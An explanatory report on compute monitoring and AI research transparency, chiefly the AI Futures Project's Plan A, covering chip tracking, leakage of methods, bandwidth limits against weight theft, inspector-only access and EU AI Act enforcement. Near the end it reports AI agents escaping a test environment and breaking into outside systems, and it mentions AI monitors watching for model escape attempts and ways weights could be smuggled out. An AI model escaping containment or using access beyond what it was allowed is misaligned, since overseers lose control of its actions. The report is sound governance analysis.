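# Compute monitoring accuracy and the design of transparency rules for AI training

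## What is tracked, what is disclosed, and why the two are linked

Compute monitoring means counting the specialised chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and checking what those chips do. Transparency rules for AI training determine whether the research behind AI systems can be seen by the public, by a body of inspectors, or by nobody outside the developer. The two are linked because a published method helps everyone who owns chips, including people whose chips no government has counted.

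Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of the most capable AI systems. Each declares its chips and admits the other's inspectors to its data centres. Both also require their developers to publish what they learn, so that neither side has to fear a secret breakthrough by the other. The inspectors then compare the declarations with factory and sales records, and the totals do not match. Some of the missing chips have probably been scrapped, and others passed through resellers who kept poor records. But a few hundred thousand could be running in a tunnel, where one government is using the other side's published research to help train a system that breaches the agreement. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a version of this situation in which the two countries find about 98.5% of existing chips and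 have to plan around the rest.

Rules adopted by the United States and China would cover most of the computing power for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems). *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts 90% of it in those two countries. But they have no agreement to limit training. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that this would not change the competition between them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in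 charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The United States already has rules that depend on counting compute, but they are unilateral and aimed at China. A regulation of 16 November 2026 requires American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

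### Compute, weights and methods

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. A model learns during training, when the chips process a huge body of data and gradually adjust the numbers that make up the model, called its weights. Running the finished model, called inference, applies those weights to a new request, such as a user's question.

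A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that most AI compute goes to running models, because popular systems answer so many requests. It estimates that one running copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can therefore skip the training and run the model on relatively little hardware. For this reason, even proposals to publish nearly all research would keep the weights secret.

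Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* bases the conversion on processing performance, so a thousand chips with half the performance of an H100 count as 500. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the same unit by default for the computing capacity available to AI companies. The unit is rough because memory and the speed at which chips exchange data also affect how well a cluster trains a large model, and two stocks of chips with the same total can differ in both.

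Compute is only one of the ingredients of AI capability. Another is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that yield the same capability from less compute. If a new training method halves the compute a given model requires, each chip that uses the method can do the work of two that don't. Such improvements need not come from bigger machines. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the 2017 design underlying today's language models, whose inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers.

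### Why governments can count chips and not ideas

The usual case for monitoring compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, who credit a 2018 work by T. Hwang as among the first to recognize compute's importance. They argue that compute has four properties that make it a good target for regulation, and that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack these properties.

Compute is detectable because frontier training needs so much of it in one system. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. The largest systems soon exceeded that size. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading ones contained more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and consumed as much power as a medium-sized city. Systems that large are hard to hide from electricity companies, planning offices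 and satellite operators.

Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their performance. Its supply is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government that wants to know how many chips exist can therefore start with the output of a few factories and trace the chips to their buyers. Anyone trying to evade monitoring could not easily set up their own supply. CNAS (2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on the whole industry, with new manufacturing capacity taking years to build.

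Ideas are harder to restrict than compute. Once a paper is on the internet, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original does nothing about the copies. States can use patents, contracts and criminal law, but these work badly across borders. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government, which tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. In their comparison of the ingredients of AI, they rate compute high on all four properties and algorithms low on detectability and excludability.

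The argument has weaknesses, and its proponents name several. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although the proponents knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground as of 2024. Developers might learn to spread one training run over many small sites. An inspector who finds a data centre still does not know what is running in it, because most data centres also handle work unrelated to AI.

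### Three quantities that people confuse

This report distinguishes three concepts. The *tracked share* is the fraction of the world's AI compute whose location and owner the monitoring parties know. *Use verification* is checking that the tracked chips are doing what their owners declared. *Detection probability* is the chance that the monitoring parties discover a hidden project within a stated time. A hidden project is an effort to develop AI on undeclared compute in breach of an agreement. The probability means little without a stated time, because a project that goes unnoticed for one year may be discovered within ten.

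Nuclear inspectors work with a similar division. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and how international inspectors regularly check those accounts at the declared facilities. Finding out whether a state also has secret facilities is a separate task, because even a perfect audit of the declared ones would not rule them out.

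Even when most of the world's chips are tracked, the rest can be enough for a very large hidden project. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and 99% of them are tracked. The monitoring parties then cannot account for 500,000. In the worst case, a single hidden project owns all of them, giving it several times as many chips as the leading supercomputers of early 2025 had.

The 99% is the share of chips that are tracked, not the chance of catching that project. If the project drew its chips at random from the world's stock, a draw of any size would almost certainly include tracked ones, and their disappearance would raise an alarm. But a cheat would use the chips that inspectors have missed, and good records of all the other chips do not help inspectors find it.

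The monitoring parties have to find the hidden project through other evidence, such as unexplained electricity use, purchases of cooling equipment, or an engineer who talks. If such evidence gives them a 10% chance of discovery each year, independent of earlier years, their chance of finding the project within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With a 30% chance each year, it rises to about 66%, although the tracked share is 99% in both cases. Better tracking can even lower the chance of discovery, because it leaves a cheat with fewer chips, and a smaller project needs less power and fewer people and so is probably harder to find.

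Use verification can also fail. Suppose owners disguise forbidden training as ordinary customer service on 2% of the tracked chips, and inspectors miss it. That training would be using 990,000 H100-equivalents in buildings with publicly known addresses, nearly twice as many as the hidden project has.

### How publication changes the tolerable error

So far the example has treated a hidden chip as worth the same whatever the hidden project knows. But its value depends on method, and publication supplies methods. Let *S* be the world's stock of compute, *t* the tracked share, and *g* the factor by which the monitored projects have improved their methods since the agreement began. Leakage, *L*, is the fraction of that progress that reaches the hidden project, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Measured in the methods of the agreement's first day, the hidden project then commands at most

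$$(1 - t) \times S \times g^{L}$$

Compute is measured in H100-equivalents. Leakage is in the exponent because improvements multiply. Half of a tenfold gain is therefore a gain of about 3.2-fold, since two such gains multiply to about ten.

Now suppose the two governments consider a hidden project dangerous once it has the equivalent of one million H100s running the original methods. This threshold is also invented. The stock is still 50 million, and the monitored projects have made their methods ten times as efficient.

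| Leakage | Worth of each hidden chip | Compute that may stay uncounted | Tracked share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | about 316,000 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 99.8% |

An agreement can tolerate inspectors losing track of one chip in fifty with no leakage, but only one in five hundred with full leakage. The acceptable error therefore depends on how much the parties publish and how fast the published methods improve. The approach fails once those methods improve so much that university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system. *Introducing Plan A* points out that anyone could then hide a few scattered machines, and two governments that distrust each other could no longer rely on a deal.

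The formula simplifies a good deal. It leaves out the hidden project's own discoveries, which raise its capability under any rule. It also assumes that the project can use everything that reaches it, although a team may read about a method and still lack the data or experienced engineers to apply it. Finally, it leaves out time, and publication can do further harm by helping a hidden project finish before inspectors find it. At a 10% chance of detection per year, a project that needs ten years to reach its goal has about a 65% chance of being detected before it finishes. If published methods cut the ten years to four, that chance falls to about 34%, even though inspections are just as effective.

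Publication has the opposite effect on declared chips, because academics and rival companies can search a data centre's published records for disguised training runs, and the owner finds it harder to guess which analysis will expose a run. If the records are secret, only a small team of inspectors can search them. A disclosure rule therefore shifts risk between declared and undeclared compute, and whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how much of each there is.

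The main proposals link tracking and disclosure in different ways. Plan A recommends total research transparency, which would make nearly all frontier research public while keeping model weights and some data secret. The forum post *total research transparency would be nice* treats this as the plan's central mechanism. Filtered transparency would show the research to inspectors and give the public redacted reports. A stricter form, algorithmic security, would keep the research, the researchers and the inspectors inside a sealed site. The third position is to halt or shrink development so that there are few new methods to leak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes preventing the creation of AI far beyond human ability until developers can build it safely, and lists the leak of sensitive information through verification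 as a drawback of its own plan.

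## The case for publishing nearly all frontier research

The proposal for total research transparency comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo released on 9 July 2026. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario of how governments might handle AI up to 2040, with supplements on subjects such as verification and security. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast a race between AI companies that led to human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A is instead a recommendation, which the AI Futures Project called "the least bad plan we currently know of" in its launch post.

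In the story, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Instead, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models, while companies keep running existing ones. Large-scale research stops for about six months. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that supervises AI development, according to the summary in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Companies then train more capable models in stages until about 2035, when the best systems match top human experts. The consortium holds capability at that level until 2039. Researchers use the time, and those systems, to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. From 2040 the consortium relaxes the limit if the alignment methods have proved safe.

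*Introducing Plan A* argues against a much longer delay because arms control agreements tend to break down eventually and every extra year gives a hidden project more time to succeed.

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, described four principles behind the deal on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first is that governments should buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. The second is total research transparency. The third is that access to AI should spread widely, which he expects to follow from slower and more open research. The fourth is that the process should be reversible. If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres they have built since it began, so that nobody restarts the race with far more compute than before.

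Publication replaces much of the detailed rule-writing that a treaty would otherwise need. The countries agree to see all of each other's research and argue about a method when somebody objects to it, so they do not have to settle in advance which methods are too dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which might let an AI learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice, and a frantic debate begins. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan offers governments no procedure, short of destruction, for settling such a dispute. The objection is serious because the deal leaves so many of its rules to later argument, and two rival governments can both see a breakthrough and still disagree about whether to ban it.

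### How the data centres would work

Plan A calls for open research, model weights that even the spy agencies of powerful states cannot steal, and continued access to frontier models for ordinary customers. It tries to reconcile these aims by dividing large AI data centres into two kinds.

Inference data centres run only approved models. These data centres serve chatbots, robots and almost all work by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Customers can send any request, but only verified model outputs can leave, so the weights should stay inside.

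Companies train new models and run experiments in research data centres. These carry more risk, because a company could use one to start an intelligence explosion. Each is a campus where several technology companies own and operate separate buildings. American and Chinese auditors use monitoring devices to make sure that every company logs its activities in two internal databases.

The *opaque internal database* holds whatever should stay secret, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs), some of the training data and some hyperparameters (settings researchers choose for a training run). No human can look at it directly. As *total research transparency would be nice* points out, the plan therefore hides the weights from AI researchers as well as from the public.

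The *transparent internal database* holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' chains of thought (the reasoning steps they write out before answering). Only researchers on the campus can read it directly, but outsiders can request anything in it. Whatever outsiders receive also goes into a *transparent public database* that anyone can read for free. The public database also records all other information that enters or leaves the campus, as well as what researchers do on its machines.

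Outsiders have to request material because the plan limits the data leaving a campus to about one megabyte per second. A continuous auction allocates this bandwidth. Members of the public can also buy compute on the campus and use it on the same terms as a frontier company's own staff. They could experiment on a half-trained model, follow its error rate during training, or have an AI system run an analysis for them.

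For example, a university group might suspect that a new model favours its developer's commercial interests. The group buys compute on the campus, asks the half-trained model several thousand test questions, and has an AI system search the training records for material that could explain the answers. The results come to 50 megabytes, so the group bids for 50 seconds of the outgoing connection. Once the files have left the campus, the developer's rivals can check them and a newspaper can report on them. The group never has access to the weights.

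The example shows some problems with this arrangement. The group pays for the bandwidth and everybody gets the results, so other groups have a reason to wait for someone else to pay. The narrow connection also restricts honest outsiders, not just thieves. If a campus produced 10 terabytes of logs a day, less than 1% of them could leave. People elsewhere would depend heavily on summaries written by AI systems on the campus, and would need some way to check them.

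Plan A also sorts the uses of finished models by risk:

| Risk tier | Uses | Where the model runs | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | AI research itself | Research data centres, on machines that inspectors have verified run models and do not train them | Logged with other research, under extra controls on what the AI can do |
| High | Building robots, chips or chipmaking equipment; research relevant to engineered pandemics | Inference data centres | The operator must log what the AI does |
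| Lower | Everything else, including most commercial use | Inference data centres | The operator may keep none, if the model is behind the frontier |

Models in the lower tier would still refuse some requests, and filters would still screen for misuse. Guards would carry the high-risk logs, and some of the others, to the research campuses for safety researchers to study. Total research transparency covers how companies make AI systems and leaves most conversations with them private. Kokotajlo made the same distinction to Rodriguez and Cox, saying that people obviously want privacy when they talk to ChatGPT.

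### What the bandwidth limit protects

The limit exploits a difference in size. One megabyte holds about a million characters of plain text, so a description of a new training method could leave the campus in well under a second. Weights take up far more space. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. If a thief controls a share *s* of a connection with capacity *B*, the time needed to copy a file of size *W* is

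$$T = \frac{W}{s \times B}$$

At one megabyte per second, the connection carries about 86 gigabytes a day, so a thief using all of it would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. This is only an illustration, because the model size is invented and the cited limit is approximate. The table also covers thieves who control less of the connection, and a compressed copy that stores each weight in half a byte, which usually reduces quality somewhat.

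| Thief's share of the connection | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 7.6 months | 1.9 months |
| 1% | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.3% | 21 years | 5.3 years |

A thief who used the whole connection would shut out every other bidder for three weeks, and somebody would surely notice. A careful thief would use a small share and disguise the weights, perhaps by encoding them in harmless-looking reports. At 1% of the connection, copying all the weights would take more than six years, and by then the model would probably be out of date. According to *Introducing Plan A*, stealing the weights over the network would take decades. That estimate fits a limit of one megabyte per second only if the thief gets about 0.3% of the connection or less, or if the weights are hundreds of times larger than in this example. The theft would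 take less time if each campus had its own connection and the thief could use several at once.

The limit therefore delays theft and gives monitors time to discover it, but it does not prevent theft by other routes. Companies have to send finished weights from the research campuses to the inference data centres, and moving two terabytes in an hour takes more than 500 megabytes per second. That link needs its own protection, as do the inference data centres, which hold the weights and must send out enough data to serve customers. A person could also carry two terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive. *Introducing Plan A* describes guards who search people for such drives, and AI systems from other companies and countries that watch each model for escape attempts and report anything suspicious to human monitors. In the plan, other people test the security by attacking it.

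Even with all this, secrecy is hard to maintain against a determined government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without their own government's help. Plan A provides that help, but it also brings American and Chinese auditors onto every campus. Those two governments are among the most likely to steal weights, so the guards would have to search the auditors too.

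### Why the authors accept that methods will leak

The bandwidth limit cannot keep methods secret, and the authors do not want it to. They guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under their proposal, compared with nearly half under filtered transparency, where public reports are redacted.

The gap is fairly small because the authors consider it extremely difficult to keep algorithms secret from a nation-state. A researcher who understands a new method can memorise it and leave with it. If staff regularly come and go, the authors expect them to pass most of the algorithms to their governments. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping everyone on site, but the rest of the world would then have to trust the auditors' judgement. The authors therefore think looser secrecy would give up much of the public scrutiny and still let many of the methods leak.

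They also favor openness because they say poor regulation of AI is the failure that currently concerns them most, and secrecy would make it harder to regulate well. They worry less about the help that openness gives to hidden projects. Under Plan A, governments have to decide how quickly capabilities may rise, which algorithms to allow, and whether to accept safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use. If the research is secret, the only experts with current knowledge work for the regulated companies and have a strong interest in the outcome. Publishing it lets academics, rival companies and anyone else with the skill look for mistakes.

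The authors worry less about hidden projects because they expect such projects to have so little compute. In the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

This ranking is a judgement, and either half could be wrong. A hidden project might have more chips than the authors assume, or get more out of published methods. Public scrutiny might fail to improve regulation, in which case the leaks would have brought little benefit. Governments can repeal a bad rule but cannot take back a published method, though the harm would be just as permanent if a bad rule let a company build a system nobody could control. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, acknowledged that the group had "tons of uncertainty"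 about the best strategy and invited others to work out rival plans in similar detail.

The authors expect total research transparency to have several other benefits. More alignment researchers would get access to the latest models, and companies would lose much of their incentive to race for better algorithms. Breaches of safety agreements should be easier to spot. Smaller companies and other countries could catch up with the leaders, making it harder for one group to gain extreme power. Developers would find it difficult to train hidden loyalties into their models, and the public, courts and legislatures could better supervise both companies and the government. The authors also think openness would leave people better prepared for unforeseen problems.

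### Getting progress from chips instead of ideas

In the scenario, the consortium addresses leakage mainly by reducing the number of new methods that could leak. It steers companies towards improving their models mostly through larger training runs, and it tries to limit algorithmic progress. Where progress does occur, the consortium favours methods that are hard to use elsewhere. Huge libraries of training tasks, software designed around particular chips, and techniques that only work at very large scale are all harder to pass on than a new model architecture or a better optimisation procedure, which can spread through a single paper.

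An example with invented numbers shows why the source of progress matters. Suppose the monitored projects have 100 million H100-equivalents and a hidden project has 500,000, a ratio of 200 to 1. The monitored projects then become ten times as capable, measured by the compute the old methods would need. If they do this by using ten times as many chips, and auditors follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, the hidden project gains nothing and the ratio rises to 2,000 to 1. If they do it by publishing methods that are ten times as efficient, and the hidden project can use all of them, the ratio stays at 200 to 1 and the hidden project now has the equivalent of 5 million chips running the old methods.

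Relying on chips has a drawback: the world accumulates much more compute while the deal lasts. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement then collapsed, countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had, so the plan includes destroying new data centres. The answer to leakage therefore depends on governments keeping a further promise, to destroy some of their most valuable property when they trust each other least.

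The plan's critics disagree about whether to restrict compute or research. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one commenter argued that rules for giant data centres could not prevent researchers from discovering and publishing an algorithm so efficient that it made modest hardware dangerous. The commenter wanted legal limits on teaching and publishing advanced methods, like those the United States has applied to military radar and nuclear weapons. Someone replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. Another participant thought that small laboratories were unlikely to make such a discovery, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

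Another contributor to the discussion preferred the reverse of the authors' approach. Governments would tightly restrict the chip supply and let methods keep improving, though more slowly because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The contributor thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would avoid building up a huge stock of chips, but more of the remaining progress could leak.

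How well Plan A's approach works depends on whether governments can control the direction of research at all. Total research transparency helps them notice a new method, but by then the method is already public. Plan A accepts this and expects any hidden project to get a newly discovered approach to AI immediately, with no way to undo it. The limits on algorithmic progress therefore have to work before a discovery, when regulators can only guess which line of research will produce one.

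### The political cost

The authors expect leading AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose total research transparency. A company whose main advantage is its algorithms would lose that advantage, and governments rarely want to give rivals information to use against them. The authors also concede that openness might discourage some safety research. A company that could not hide embarrassing results, such as evidence that its model misbehaves, might prefer not to look for them.

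Kokotajlo's plan would even give the public access to advanced models that companies now use only for internal testing. He predicted that companies would not like it, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, which relayed a report in the Washington Post.

People who like the idea have similar doubts about its chances. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, writes that the plan would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to wipe out hugely valuable intellectual property and asking the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expects that a more limited system of outside audits will probably have to do instead. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put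 aside politics and greed.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post raised another obstacle, arguing that a US government that really believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would take over the AI companies. Plan A assumes that several companies still own and run the research campuses. If the government had nationalised the companies, the secrets would be its own, and it might be even less willing to publish them.

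According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments do adopt it. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, partly because Chinese progress draws heavily on American progress. That order may be easier to achieve, but if the American rules included total research transparency from the start, China would receive the methods before it had declared its chips or admitted any inspectors.

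## The case for letting inspectors see the research but not the public

Two governments can check each other's AI projects without showing the research to everybody else. If American and Chinese inspectors can read the code and logs at every declared site, each government can find out whether the other is keeping the agreement there. A criminal group or a hidden project in a third country gains nothing from these inspections unless somebody passes the methods on, whereas under total research transparency it could read them in the public database.

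Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies in other industries routinely show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who attack computer systems to find weaknesses. They want AI auditors to have similar access to the insides of models, training processes, records of how a company uses its compute, and staff. The auditors would publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that publication could replace such audits, because much of the material takes expertise to interpret and some of it should stay confidential.

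Rival governments have a further reason to restrict access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that agreements to share AI knowledge depend mainly on whether the receiving state can show that it won't use the knowledge against the sender. Publication makes the knowledge available to everyone, and most recipients have made no commitment about how they will use it.

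Governments that start by showing the research only to inspectors can still publish it once they have a better count of the world's chips. If the United States regulated its own companies first, as Kokotajlo now prefers, American inspectors could read the research from the start, and China would get access only after declaring its chips.

### Filtered transparency and its three exits

The AI Futures Project developed a version of this idea, called filtered transparency, as an alternative to its own recommendation. Under this plan, researchers and their chips stay inside a guarded boundary, where American and Chinese auditors also work. The auditors have enough access to check compliance with the agreement and judge whether the research is safe. Any information may enter, but only model weights, auditors' reports and people may leave.

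The weights go to the inference data centres over the same kind of fast connection that total research transparency would need. Someone who stole the weights in transit could run the model and work out its architecture, but would learn much less about how the company trained it.

The reports describe what the models can do and which features of their design matter for safety. Both governments have to approve a report before it leaves, and they can publish a redacted version. Depending on how much they remove, the public could learn almost as much as under total research transparency or have little more than the auditors' word to rely on.

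A dishonest auditor could also hide data in the wording of a report. The AI Futures Project worries that someone could smuggle out model weights this way, but ordinary written reports are too small. A 100-page report contains roughly 300 kilobytes of text. Even if every character were stolen data, a two-terabyte model would need more than six million reports, so the danger from weights is serious only if the reports come with large data files. A new training method, however, might fit in a single report.

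The AI Futures Project expects most methods to leak through people, because researchers remember them. Redacting the reports does not prevent these leaks, which continue as long as staff come and go, so each new method could also leak.

The auditors also take home what they learn, and they work for the two governments best placed to run a large hidden project. Filtered transparency therefore protects least against the parties to the agreement. It protects more against criminals, small groups and states without good spies, who would have to rely on the redacted reports. Even a government with a source inside might learn less than it would from publication. A person remembers the main idea of a method more easily than thousands of lines of code or the results of every failed experiment, and a hidden project would have to spend time and compute reconstructing the rest.

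### Algorithmic security and the people who cannot leave

Algorithmic security tries to stop people from taking research secrets out of the site. Researchers live there and can neither leave nor send information out. The auditors have to stay too, because they have read the same code and could describe it to others. Their detailed reports also stay inside. Finished weights still go to the inference data centres, so the public can use new models without learning how companies made them.

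The drawback is that outsiders can no longer check the auditors' judgement. Suppose a company inside the site wants to use a new training method. The American auditors think it is safe, but their Chinese colleagues suspect that it teaches models to hide their intentions. Both teams could describe the problem to their governments under filtered transparency, and the governments could consult other experts. Under algorithmic security, the people inside have to resolve the disagreement themselves. The two governments might learn the outcome only when a new model arrives at the inference data centres, and would have little evidence for judging whether the decision was right.

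Each government would therefore have to choose auditors it could trust for a long time. The auditors would live among the researchers whose work they were judging, and a government that began to doubt an auditor could not simply call them home for questioning. It is also unclear when anyone could leave, because a method is worth stealing until hidden projects have found it or something better, which could take years. Many good researchers would refuse a job on those terms.

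Even confinement this strict might fail. The AI Futures Project says algorithmic security may be able to keep methods from the most capable states, but it roughly guesses that 14% of algorithmic progress would still leak.

### Why inspection itself can be a threat

Harack and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal information to show that it is complying, and a rival may be able to use that information against it. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to count nuclear weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

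They identify three conditions that affect how severe the trade-off is. It gets worse when the information is very sensitive. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. It also gets worse when a check reveals more than the agreement requires. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to collect information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. The trade-off largely disappears if the rival's spies already know everything an inspection would reveal.

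AI research does badly on all three. Training code is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an inspector who reads it to check one rule also learns the rest of the method. Spies can sometimes steal details, but Harack and colleagues do not expect them to provide a reliable, continuous view of the computations in a rival's data centres. Technical tools might eventually confirm compliance without showing anyone the code, which would ease the problem considerably.

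The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing even the location or capacity of compute could reveal other strategic information. An inspector wants to confirm that every chip is at its declared address, but an army that depends on those chips may not want a rival to know where they are.

A second difficulty is that proving something exists is much easier than proving it does not, which Harack and colleagues call an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has a powerful AI system by demonstrating it, but to prove that no team in the country is building one, it would have to let inspectors into a great many places that have nothing to do with AI. Each state in a mutual agreement faces this problem, though it is probably harder for a state that mixes AI research with military work and has more sensitive sites to open. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend keeping AI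 facilities away from such sites.

Inspecting the declared sites cannot prove that there are no others, and publishing the research from those sites cannot prove it either.

The argument for publishing the research is weaker if the main fear is a secret data centre, because public access to the declared ones helps only indirectly, while the published methods would help whoever runs the secret one. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years while protecting most secrets, but only if they make a serious effort to build the necessary equipment.

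### What European inspectors may see

The European Union has given its officials unusually broad access to AI companies' research. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

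*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for source code, model weights, access to the machines that host the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This keeps the tests secret from the developer, whereas Plan A would publish a record of everything researchers and visitors do on a campus.

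The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must first consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it generally may not disclose business secrets from the documents it collects, though the accused company's outside lawyers and technical advisers can see the file under strict conditions.

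The public gets much less information. Companies must publish a summary of each model's training content so that copyright holders can tell whether it included their work. Many had not done so when enforcement began. In late August the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also sent questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring to developers of some of the most advanced models, without officially naming them.

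The AI Office shares some information with a slightly wider group. In November it briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose two chairs come from a non-profit organisation and an AI company. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the briefing covered enforcement, AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such a briefing could help the forum's members ask better questions, but it did not let them examine a model's code themselves.

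European law may also apply to the research too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its own models had accessed other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubted that the Act covered these incidents. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped and affected the European market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disputed the Act's scope.

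The outcome is important for using the AI Act as a model for an international agreement. A dangerous new method appears during research, perhaps long before a company sells anything based on it. The Act gives the Commission some earlier warning because, as the European Commission explains, companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the Commission would learn far less from this notification than auditors would from daily access under filtered transparency.

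### When the inspectors are overworked, captured or wrong

The main objection to letting only inspectors see the research is that a small group will miss things and outsiders will have to accept its conclusions anyway. Hardly anyone else would be able to notice the inspectors' mistakes.

The Commission has already had trouble finding out what happened in the summer's incidents. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law required but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes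 com IA* (2026). Hardwareluxx reported that Anthropic found its three cases only by going back through more than 140,000 test runs.

These officials were working from reports that companies had sent them. Inspectors stationed inside a company could look at the test runs directly. *total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR researcher, especially favors such embedded assessments, though METR's first one involved just one of its employees. A team that small would have to choose which few records to read.

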